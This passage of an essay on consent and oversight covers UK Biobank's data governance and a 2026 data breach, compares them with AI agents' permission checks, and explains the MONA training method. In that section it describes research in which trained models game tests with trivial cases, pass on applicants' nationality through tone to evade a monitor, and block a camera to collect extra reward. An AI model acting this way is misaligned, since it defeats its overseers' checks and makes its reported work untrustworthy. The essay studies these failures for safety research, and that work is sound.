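This is a good argument against requiring biobanks to offer each donor a personal menu of options, but it is less convincing about the limits of what donors have permitted. An airline chooses the route, but it may not take passengers to a different country because its experts think they would be more useful there. Similarly, a biobank's expertise qualifies it to judge whether a study is sound, but gives it no special standing to decide whether donors agreed to that kind of study.

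Sheehan and colleagues accept some limits. They want the governing body to follow the biobank's original purpose, to be open and independent, and to include patients and members of the public. Donors should receive updates and be able to withdraw, and the biobank may need to ask for their consent again if it changes its policy or its approach to data access.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, meaning trust in people who are competent, honest and reliable, rather than simply more trust. The focus groups show that some donors trust UK Biobank, but whether they are right to depends on its conduct. In 2018, Wylie Burke, Laura Beskow and colleagues applied a similar idea to genomic research. They argued that when future uses cannot be predicted, people seeking consent should explain who will make the decisions and by what criteria, and that researchers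 should study whether those decision processes deserve trust.

These arguments suggest that consent to an institution's decisions depends on four things:

| What must exist | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Known rules | Nobody can tell which decisions the donor agreed to accept |
| Independent review | People who want a particular use also decide whether the consent covers it |
| Notice of change | Donors remain in an arrangement that differs from the one they joined |
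| Exit | Donors who object cannot stop further use |

All four affect the normative weight of the consent. Its safety weight depends instead on whether the institution can control what people do with the data after it gives them access.

### How UK Biobank decides who gets access

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee describes how researchers get access to the data (UK Biobank, 2026). Applicants must be genuine researchers planning health-related research in the public interest, but they can come from universities, charities, governments or companies anywhere in the world. Staff check each institution's record and screen researchers against sanctions lists. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, reviews applications, and the Access Committee refers some to an ethics committee or a group of participants for comment. The institution then signs a three-year contract to keep the data secure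 and not pass them on. UK Biobank publishes a summary of every project.

The rules are therefore public, but "health-related research in the public interest" is so broad that donors cannot easily tell what it excludes. Barn mentions one fairly clear exclusion, for research funded by the tobacco industry. UK Biobank stated it in an FAQ that no longer seems to be on its website.

The review is also less independent than it once was. A separate Ethics and Governance Council used to check that research matched UK Biobank's purpose, though one critic called it "toothless". UK Biobank has replaced it with an ethics committee of its own board. Ethox still provides outside advice, but its director, Michael Parker, is one of Sheehan's co-authors. The reviewers therefore include someone already committed to the institution's authority, though this does not count against the argument he made with Sheehan.

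Some of UK Biobank's rules changed after donors joined. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it gave them specific data to answer a question stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017, its Access Committee agreed to supply broader datasets for exploratory work. Sheehan and colleagues would treat such a change as a possible reason to ask donors for consent again. UK Biobank's chronology records the committee's agreement but no new consent.

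### Insurers and embryo scores

Barn's main complaint is that donors could not have known what they were permitting. UK Biobank told them in its leaflets that companies might use the data, but its examples were about new treatments. Insurers have since used the data to improve their predictions of risk, which caused a public outcry when it became known.

UK Biobank had promised in the leaflet to keep "any individual's information, samples or test result" from insurers and employers. It evidently meant information that identifies someone, but a row of data about one unnamed person is also an individual's information, so it was reasonable for donors to read the promise as excluding insurers. UK Biobank replied that the leaflet and consent form had made clear that all types of organisation could apply. It also argued that research into the causes of disease risk is health-related and in the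 public interest, whoever does it.

That reply is a reasonable defence of the research but a weaker one of the consent. Donors could have asked for more information before joining, but, as Barn points out, they would have had to think of insurers themselves to ask about them. Members of the public had raised insurance research during an early consultation on UK Biobank's rules, so UK Biobank knew the subject was sensitive and could have named it on the form.

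The law does not settle this question. UK Biobank asks for consent to take part, but its legal grounds for processing the data are legitimate interests and the public interest. A use can therefore be lawful even if few donors realised they were permitting it.

Barn also objects to products that grew out of approved research. In 2015, a researcher gained access to study the genetics of traits including height and cognitive ability, and later co-founded a US company that screens embryos during fertility treatment. That company now screens only for disease risk. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, gained access in 2023. Undercover investigators found that it claimed it had helped parents choose embryos by predicted intelligence and could offer a gain of more than six IQ points. Barn argues that such scores are scientifically contested, risk reviving eugenics and are not what donors joined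 to support.

A committee cannot foresee every product that a study might lead to, and once researchers publish their results, anyone can build on them. But the committee can ask commercial applicants what they plan to sell and write limits into the contract. Donors who accept the committee's authority have accepted that it will sometimes misjudge a study, but they have not necessarily endorsed every later product. The people who approve and sell these products remain responsible for them.

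### Participant data for sale

In March 2026, *The Guardian* reported that researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank participants' data in public code repositories. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told donors that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. The campaign group medConfidential replied in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that UK Biobank did not know who its users were, pointing out that it sends legal notices only after failing to identify or reach the researcher responsible. Collins was addressing the harm to donors so far, while medConfidential was objecting to a loss of control.

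UK Biobank learned of a more serious breach on 14 April, when an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings, one of them advertising records on all 500,000 donors, and linked them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals reported that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. The source of the third listing remained unclear, and UK Biobank could not verify what the hospitals reported. The data did not include names or addresses. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although its own contractor obtained an extract from one seller.

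More careful review of the applications would probably not have prevented this, because the people who reportedly exported the data had never applied. Since 2024, UK Biobank had made most researchers work on its online platform and had blocked downloads of the original files. But researchers could still export their results, and UK Biobank had no check on whether a file of "results" contained individual donors' records. It was planning an automated check, and estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. In 2025, it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep records from family doctors off the platform until such a check existed, but it continued to provide donors' other health data without one.

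Older copies are an even harder problem. Around 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that governance must therefore continue after a biobank grants access, with technical controls and institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data. The breach supports this argument. It also shows why consent cannot replace security, since donors' agreement to let approved researchers use their data could not stop someone from borrowing a password.

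UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and banned the institutions involved. It initially expected to reopen the platform in early May. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an outside firm had confirmed the platform's security, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval.

### What notice and withdrawal achieved

A minister announced the breach in Parliament on 23 April, nine days after the warning, and UK Biobank published a statement on its website at the same time. It emailed about 313,000 donors between 28 April and 1 May, and mailed letters to another 112,000 by 7 May. The Oversight Committee concluded that this took too long, and that the delay was the main reason donors were dissatisfied. UK Biobank now plans to be able to contact all donors on the same day.

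By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed it. Those 158 were about one in 2,700 of the people UK Biobank could contact. The small number of withdrawals is better evidence of continuing consent than the unchanged settings in CHRIS, because UK Biobank had tried to tell all of these people about the breach. But even a donor who was angry about it had little to gain by leaving. Withdrawal stops future use, but it cannot retrieve a file from a seller or from a university that never confirmed deletion. It also removes the donor's data from research they may still want to support.

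UK Biobank's consent form permits continued use of donors' data after they die or lose mental capacity, when they can no longer withdraw. Its youngest recruits are now in their fifties, so more donors will be in this position over time. Independent review matters more for these donors because they have no other way to limit how their data is used.

### Researchers who would rather not ask

Other fields also have gaps in how they ask donors for new consent. In *From consent to participatory governance*, Bührman, Geille and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 experts about research that turns patients' cells into stem cells and uses them to test existing drugs against rare neurological diseases. The cells can last indefinitely, and many of the patients are children. Several interviewees thought researchers might need new consent when technology changes, when a company wants the cells, or when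 a child grows up. None knew of a standard procedure for obtaining it.

Some researchers were reluctant to contact donors because the donors might withdraw. The worry is understandable, because a single cell line may be hard to replace, but it is a poor reason not to ask. Researchers who don't ask because they fear the answer have some reason to doubt that they have the donor's agreement. Their reluctance also shows why the decision to ask should not rest only with the people who would lose the cells.

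The interviewees also disagreed about what the existing consents covered. A data expert thought that paying a company to screen drugs on the cells counted as commercial exploitation. A stem-cell researcher thought the term meant selling the cells or products made from them. If specialists read the same restriction so differently, a donor who agreed to "no commercial use" cannot know what a biobank will allow.

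### The same conditions at an AI company

Someone who relies on an AI company's safeguards to control an agent's actions also accepts decisions before they are made. The rules are partly known, since Anthropic has explained what its automated check in Claude Code treats as permission, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. But someone still has to decide whether a particular action falls within the rules, just as someone has to decide whether a study counts as "health-related research".

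Independent review of Anthropic's check is weaker than it was for UK Biobank, which had to put its reading of the consent form to a regulator. Anthropic designed the check, published the evidence for it, made it the default, and decides what counts as a user's permission to overwrite a project's history. It also has an interest in agents that interrupt people less often, much as the stem-cell researchers have an interest in keeping their cells.

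The notice is better timed than UK Biobank's because the user can see it before the agent acts, although a single line at the top of a terminal session is easy to miss. The check also examines most risky actions as they happen, whereas UK Biobank reviewed the project at the start and did not inspect the files that researchers took away.

A user can switch back to Manual mode at any time, although this does not recall a file the agent has already sent. Switching back can also leave the user less protected, whereas withdrawing from a biobank ends a donor's exposure to new uses of their data. A user who keeps using the agent without the automated check must rely on their own answers to permission prompts, which stopped far fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

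## Training an AI on a person's approval of each step

Permission prompts and automated checks screen a proposal after the agent has made it. Developers can also use approval earlier, by training the agent to make the kind of proposal that people approve. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested building AI systems on this principle and called them approval-directed agents.

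### Acting on an expected rating

An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer, after careful thought, would rate each possible action. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than looking for the one with the best results. In chess, it would play the move its overseer thinks best, even if it could find a stronger one.

Christiano accepted this loss partly because he expected mistakes in the design to do less damage. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it against its owners' wishes and conceal the problem. He expected an approval-directed agent whose overseer rated actions carelessly to do only careless work.

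The ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. To prevent this, the overseer must rate crossing an unsafe bridge far below taking an unnecessary detour. Clicks on "yes" and "no" in a permission prompt would make poor ratings because they don't record how bad a mistake would be.

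The problem is harder when the overseer knows less than the system, because the overseer will rate some bad actions highly and an agent that searches for high ratings may find them. Christiano's Arbital essay *In defense of maximization* suggests that the overseer get help from other AI systems of similar ability. They could raise the strongest objections to a proposal, or two agents could argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. This works if somebody raises the objection that matters and the overseer can judge it. A method from Google DeepMind is meant for cases where the overseer never notices the problem.

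### Leaving later results out of the reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Systems trained this way sometimes earn a high reward by means their designers would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. The paper is about multi-step reward hacking, which works only if the system takes at least two particular steps. The invoice disclosure had a similar structure, although an attacker caused it.

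Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each step *i* so as to maximise:

rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, E[…] is the expected value of the rewards for all later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, Aᵢ:

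rᵢ + Aᵢ

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much a step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what later comes of the step. The system receives a new reward and a new approval for each step. At the end of the run, the training software splits the record into one-step episodes and adjusts the system on each of them separately. A high reward in step 5 therefore reinforces what the system did in step 5, but not what it did in step 1 to make that reward possible.

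In a hypothetical example, an agent does a company's bookkeeping in two steps. It sets up an error check, then processes the invoices and is rewarded for the share that pass the check. The agent can set up a thorough check or one that ignores errors in foreign invoices. The overseer finds the weaker check slightly odd but does not realise what it will let through.

| | Thorough check | Weak check |
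|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the check | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Later reward for processing the invoices | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Total under ordinary training | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| What MONA counts when training the first step | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the weak check because the later reward outweighs the overseer's mild doubt, whereas MONA favours the thorough one. The overseer only had to see no reason to prefer the weak check, and did not have to foresee the harm. If the overseer had given both checks 0.6, MONA would not have pushed the agent towards either, and the choice would have depended on the agent's existing tendencies.

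Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under MONA, the system has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but none to influence later situations or rewards. The proof concerns only the incentives that training creates, so a system may have acquired a long-term aim in some other way. The system also still has an incentive to make the present step look good to the overseer.

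### Softball tests, loan decisions and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same ratings and rewards for both methods. The approval came from a calculation or a frozen language model (one that training no longer changes), and no human overseers took part.

In the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but the researchers did not ask it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The copy stood in for an overseer who can judge only part of the work. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

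After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted code that returned any list unchanged. Averaged over ten runs, this model scored higher than the MONA model on the tests it had written but lower on a separate set of good tests.

It is less obvious why MONA avoided the trivial tests, since they were correct and should have earned full marks. Daniel Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the lead researchers, about this in *43*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lindner thought that the rating model had probably given some credit for variety without instructions to do so, and that Gemini did not initially tend to write trivial tests. The team had not tried ratings based on correctness alone. The result therefore seems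 to depend on an overseer with at least a vague sense that ten identical tests are a bad idea.

The second task was to judge invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without nationality was:

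0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the model with ordinary training scored much higher. The monitor almost never found a reference to nationality in either model's summaries, but the model with ordinary training had learned to convey it through tone. For a teacher with $355 a year left after expenses, its summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, the nationality the data favoured, but stressed how little money was left when an otherwise identical applicant was English. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. A person approving these summaries one at a time would have had little reason to refuse any of them.

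The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not be why it hid the information. In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's signal so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone.

The third task allowed longer sequences. An agent on a four-by-four grid had up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. It earned a reward of 1 for each box, but the run ended when a camera detected the first one going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. To set the approval, the researchers calculated how much reward an expert that pushed in only one box could still earn from each position. Such an expert gains nothing from a blocked camera, so blocking it earned the agent no extra approval.

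*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the released data from a version with a neural network. The ordinary agent ended up cheating in 91.5% of runs and doing the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that had started out always cheating, which suggests that it does more than keep a new agent from discovering the trick.

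The researchers also varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agents were trained to optimize. Agents trained with a short horizon behaved well, and those trained with a long one learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to become competent, but they still did the task without cheating over a range of horizons. Lindner had expected errors to do more harm. Random errors are a mild test because a human overseer's mistakes often share a cause and err in the same direction.

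A fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave no useful comparison. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce lasting collusion, but the agents only experimented with it before returning to honest bidding.

MONA earned less measured reward in all three successful tasks, as expected of a method that does not maximise the total. It did better by the designers' real standard because the researchers had chosen tasks whose measured reward was faulty. If the reward had been accurate, earning less of it would have meant performing worse.

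### Cheating that fits in one step

MONA does not remove the incentive to cheat within a single step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and the researchers had to penalise long code to discourage this. Flattery is another example, because a model can flatter a user in a single reply.

Developers therefore have to choose steps short enough for an overseer to judge. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Short steps help when harm takes time to build up, but an agent that can delete a database with one command needs another safeguard.

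Looking only a short way ahead does not guarantee good long-term results either. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of two paths with different rewards at each of three steps, which can be written as +1, −10, +100 and −1, +10, −100. A system that looks one step ahead picks the first path and earns 91 in total. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, picks the second path and earns −91. The short-sighted system does better by luck, and it could also arrive at a harmful plan by chance if each step happened to look good.

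### Approval that lets the outcome back in

Cheating can return when the overseer's forecast is based on evidence of what the step leads to. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, let that model make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The system learned to cheat again by writing summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. Although it no longer had an incentive to cooperate with its later self, it had an incentive to influence whoever finished the task.

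They list six ways of producing the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rejects anything the overseer could not carry out |
| How useful the step looks if the system continues | Rejects anything whose point the overseer cannot see |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high score without reporting that it comes from cheating |
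| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The system can nudge the overseer towards a bad result |
| The result when the system finishes the task in a simulation | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The real result | The same as ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, so scoring every step is not enough to make training safe. *Process supervision*, a common name for step-by-step scoring, often still trains the system to maximise the sum of the scores. Some methods in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also mix outcomes into the scores, by combining them with test results or adjusting them with hindsight.

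The ban on rewarding outcomes need not be absolute. In the discussion below a blog post on *MONA* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one reply considers an agent that books restaurants and an inattentive overseer who approves a click on the wrong link. The reply recommends letting the overseer see the page that loads next, which should prevent many silly errors and seems safe. The overseer must still not reward the eventual booking.

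### An overseer who foresees the success but not the method

An overseer who never observes an outcome can still base their approval on a forecast of it. Filan takes an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes a book and a person judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the person foresees that the book will sell well but not that it will be propaganda, they will approve the opening because of the book it leads to, even though that book is bad. The same could happen with a business plan if the overseer can tell that it will make money but not that it will do so through fraud.

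A little more foresight can make an overseer's approval worse. An overseer who does not know that the weak error check will raise the pass rate gives it no credit for doing so, and one who understands exactly how the check works will reject it. The dangerous overseer knows that the pass rate will rise but not why. In the bookkeeping example, an overseer who had seen a forecast of the pass rate might rate the weak check 0.9, and MONA would then train the agent to choose it.

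Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely, because someone who can predict a good result usually has some idea of how it will come about. That may be true of a person thinking a plan through, but it is less convincing for organisations, where managers routinely approve projects based on a revenue forecast and leave the method to others. Instructing overseers to approve only benefits whose cause they can explain could help.

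### Good plans that nobody understands

That instruction would also make the overseer reject some excellent plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. The researchers doubt that a program trained with MONA would have learned it, because no overseer would have predicted its value.

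Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is weaker than it looks. Lee took the move seriously immediately, and the commentators seemed to grasp much of its point. Other moves that programs have introduced make sense to people only after about ten further moves, so an overseer who could look that far ahead might approve them. Filan proposes training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass its overseer.

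There is some reason to expect an AI trained this way to perform well. People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced, as Lindner says he does when reading students' research proposals. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after taking over from that step, a perfectly trained system does at least as well as the expert. But the system will still miss plans whose value the expert cannot see at all.

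The system could save some of these by explaining each plan before the overseer rates it. But the explanation also gives it another way to win approval for a bad step, and the researchers warn that this makes single-step cheating more likely. Claude Code's automatic check avoids that risk by ignoring the agent's explanations.

Refusing an opaque plan has wider effects in training than at a permission prompt. A user who refuses one command loses only that command and can ask about it, whereas an overseer's low rating makes the system less likely to propose anything similar to anyone, so people may never learn what they turned down. That loss is reasonable to accept when a plan could cause irreversible harm and the measure of success is unreliable. There is much less reason to accept it when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof.

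### Later tests of the method

Work published since the original paper has added little evidence about realistic agents. Farquhar and colleagues wrote under their blog post that the core team had moved on to other projects. They had tried more realistic tasks, but found it very hard to get reinforcement learning over many steps to work on language models at all. Lindner expected this to be easier by mid-2025, and said realistic tests were the follow-up he most wanted to see.

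Heath returned to the camera task and replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. One simple model estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated but did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs.

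That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat, so the absence of cheating is little evidence of safety. The design also loses part of MONA's appeal, because somebody must label examples of cheating to train a model that recognises it, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot tell whether the AI is cheating.

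In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Later that year, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed up on this result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. If learning to cheat in training can lead to other misbehavior, waiting to correct the cheating afterwards is riskier than the earlier advice assumed.

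### Whether a rating permits anything

The approval in MONA is a score, and the system takes the step whatever the score is. A high score does not release anyone from a duty. Scores therefore have no normative weight of their own, even when a person gives them with full understanding.

The rater usually lacks the authority to give permission. Like the contractor who checks a law firm's outgoing files, someone who rates bookkeeping steps for an AI company has no authority over the accounts of a business that later uses the agent.

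An agent trained on people's approval of each step still needs permission from the user's request, a standing rule or a later approval. Consent for governance does not provide that permission. Under that model, a biobank's committee looks at each study, but the people who rated the agent's training steps will never see the user's case, so the user has not left the decision to them.

Training could make that later approval more meaningful. If a system has learned to propose steps whose purpose an overseer can see, users should understand more of its proposals and so be able to validly permit more of them. This depends on who the overseers were, since a step that makes sense to a database engineer may mean nothing to the person who has to approve it.

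Training improves safety mainly by making harmful proposals rarer. Suppose it reduced them from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and users then approved harmful proposals about 0.89 times as often as harmless ones, the likelihood ratio for Anthropic's testers. The share of approved actions that are harmful would fall from about 0.9% to 0.09%, even if users were no more attentive. The tenfold reduction is invented, and no experiment has measured the real figure for a deployed agent. The ratio would probably also get worse, because the remaining harmful proposals would mostly be those that had looked good to an overseer in training.

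## Who answers for an approved action in law

If neither an agent's training nor its user's review prevents a harmful action, somebody may have to pay for the damage or explain it to a regulator. The person who clicked "approve" is the easiest to identify, but isn't automatically legally responsible.

### What the EU expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, migration control and biometric identification. Companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the relevant text, lists what overseers must be able to do. The right-hand column applies the list to an invented program that ranks job applicants:

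| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it reads foreign qualifications poorly, and notice when foreign applicants' scores suddenly drop |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Remember how easy it is to accept a high score without opening the application |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is a ranking, not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
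| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the program rejected |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the program before it sends out rejection letters |

Many users of AI agents lack the abilities that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for human oversight. For example, someone who cannot read a shell command cannot interpret the agent's output. But Article 14 would not normally help a developer using Claude Code, because ordinary coding is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

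The duty concerning over-reliance is fairly weak. It requires the builder to enable overseers to stay aware of the problem but not to show that they catch errors, and Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. Awareness may not be enough, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of security incidents approved more actions without close review than those who had not. A company might argue that an on-screen warning fulfils the duty, but a regulator could reply that Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

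The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. The law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, although a false match can do particular damage there. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the two people may work for the same organisation and that one may be the system's operator.

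The second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they always make the same errors, perhaps because they are looking at the same blurred photograph, the figure stays at 40%. The second person should decide without seeing the first person's answer, to bring the figure closer to 16%.

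These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so it also postpones the duty of organisations using these systems to appoint competent overseers. The regulation also relaxed a separate duty to train staff, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than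 ensure that it is sufficient.

Article 14 does not specify who pays when an overseer approves something harmful. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* suggests that it will matter how closely people followed the system's oversight instructions. Compensation depends on other laws, including a new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the manufacturer of defective software is liable for certain injuries and losses even without proof of negligence. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If an overseer wrongly approves the output of a defective medical system, the injured patient can still claim in full from the manufacturer.

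### Approving an act without knowing the facts

Courts have long dealt with approvals given in ignorance, because people often act for others without permission and ask for it later. US courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of this area of law. In it, the agent is the person who acts, and the principal is the person they act for. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to act. A principal ratifies an act by affirming it after it is done, and the law then treats it as authorised.

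Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind people who did not know material facts and did not realise they were missing them. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". People can also ratify an act through their behaviour. According to Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, a principal may become responsible by trying to benefit from the act or by waiting too long to object, but only if they know the material facts. If a human assistant buys an airport lounge pass without permission, an employer who finds out and then uses the lounge has probably ratified the purchase.

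An exception applies to people who know they are missing facts and approve anyway, because they have taken the risk of what they don't know. The Restatement's commentary adds that a court may infer that the principal chose to take this risk if the principal knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate.

Suppose a museum employee promises to lend a painting to another museum for six months, without the authority to do so. The employee also agrees that their own museum will pay $30,000 for insurance. The director later approves the loan without knowing about the insurance.

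| What the director knew | Does the approval bind the museum? |
|---|---|
| She believed she had heard all the important terms | Generally not |
| The employee mentioned other terms, and she said she didn't need to hear them | Yes |
| She had the contract, saw a page headed "Costs to the lender", and did not read it | Probably, because a reasonable person would have looked |

The third situation is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what counts as a warning sign. In a case described by the American Law Institute, a company called AC Referral sent an unlawful advertisement by text message, and the recipient claimed that five other companies had ratified it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the five companies in 2018. One of them, Click Media, knew that AC Referral advertised by text. The court held that because this practice was common, knowing about it would not have led a reasonable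 company to investigate whether the messages were illegal.

These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. Legal agency requires the agent's own consent, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody knew of its actions or reviewed the terms. If a user's AI agent books a non-refundable hotel room, the hotel can usually hold the user to the booking even if the user did not read the agent's plan.

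The analogy is still useful for deciding how an approval should affect the division of responsibility between the user and the company that supplied the agent. A user who accepts a plan without opening it knows they have not read it, so the exception for people who take the risk of ignorance would normally apply. Accepting a plan in advance is also closer to giving authority than to ratifying, which further weakens the user's position. A human agent who hears "go ahead" can reasonably assume the principal wants what the plan describes, even if the principal never read it.

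The user in the invoice case is in a better position, because nothing in the prompt suggested that report.csv held more than totals. By analogy with section 4.06, they did not ratify the disclosure of the raw rows. This approach is more lenient toward people who were misled than toward people who chose not to look, which seems fair. It is also close to the intermediate view that people can validly consent to something they know they don't understand.

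Accepting an unread plan should not make the user responsible for everything in it. Someone who skips a plan for fixing a failing test takes the risk that the fix will be clumsy. But they have no reason to expect from that task that the agent might email the customer list, and have hardly chosen to take that risk. A long plan headed "Move the live database" is different, because the user can tell from the heading alone that a mistake could destroy data.

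The supplier's conduct matters too. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* summarises section 8.06 of the Restatement, which covers a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty. The consent excuses the agent only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly with the principal, and disclosed all the material facts it knew or should have known would affect the principal's judgment. Software companies do not generally owe their customers such a duty. If they did, a user's "yes" would not protect a company whose agent could predict that a command would delete a folder but described the command as "tidying up".

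In YoloFS, the experimental file system described earlier, users see which files an agent's changes affect before they accept the changes. Their approval is much closer to ratification with knowledge of the facts.

### What a hundred approved prescriptions can show

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in approvals. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the system chooses from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. The pilot has three stages:

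| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample of prescriptions |

Reports differ on how physicians review the AI's prescriptions. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. In the last stage, physicians check a 10% sample each month, along with every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician at first and a weekly sample later. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events,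 and written approval from the state.

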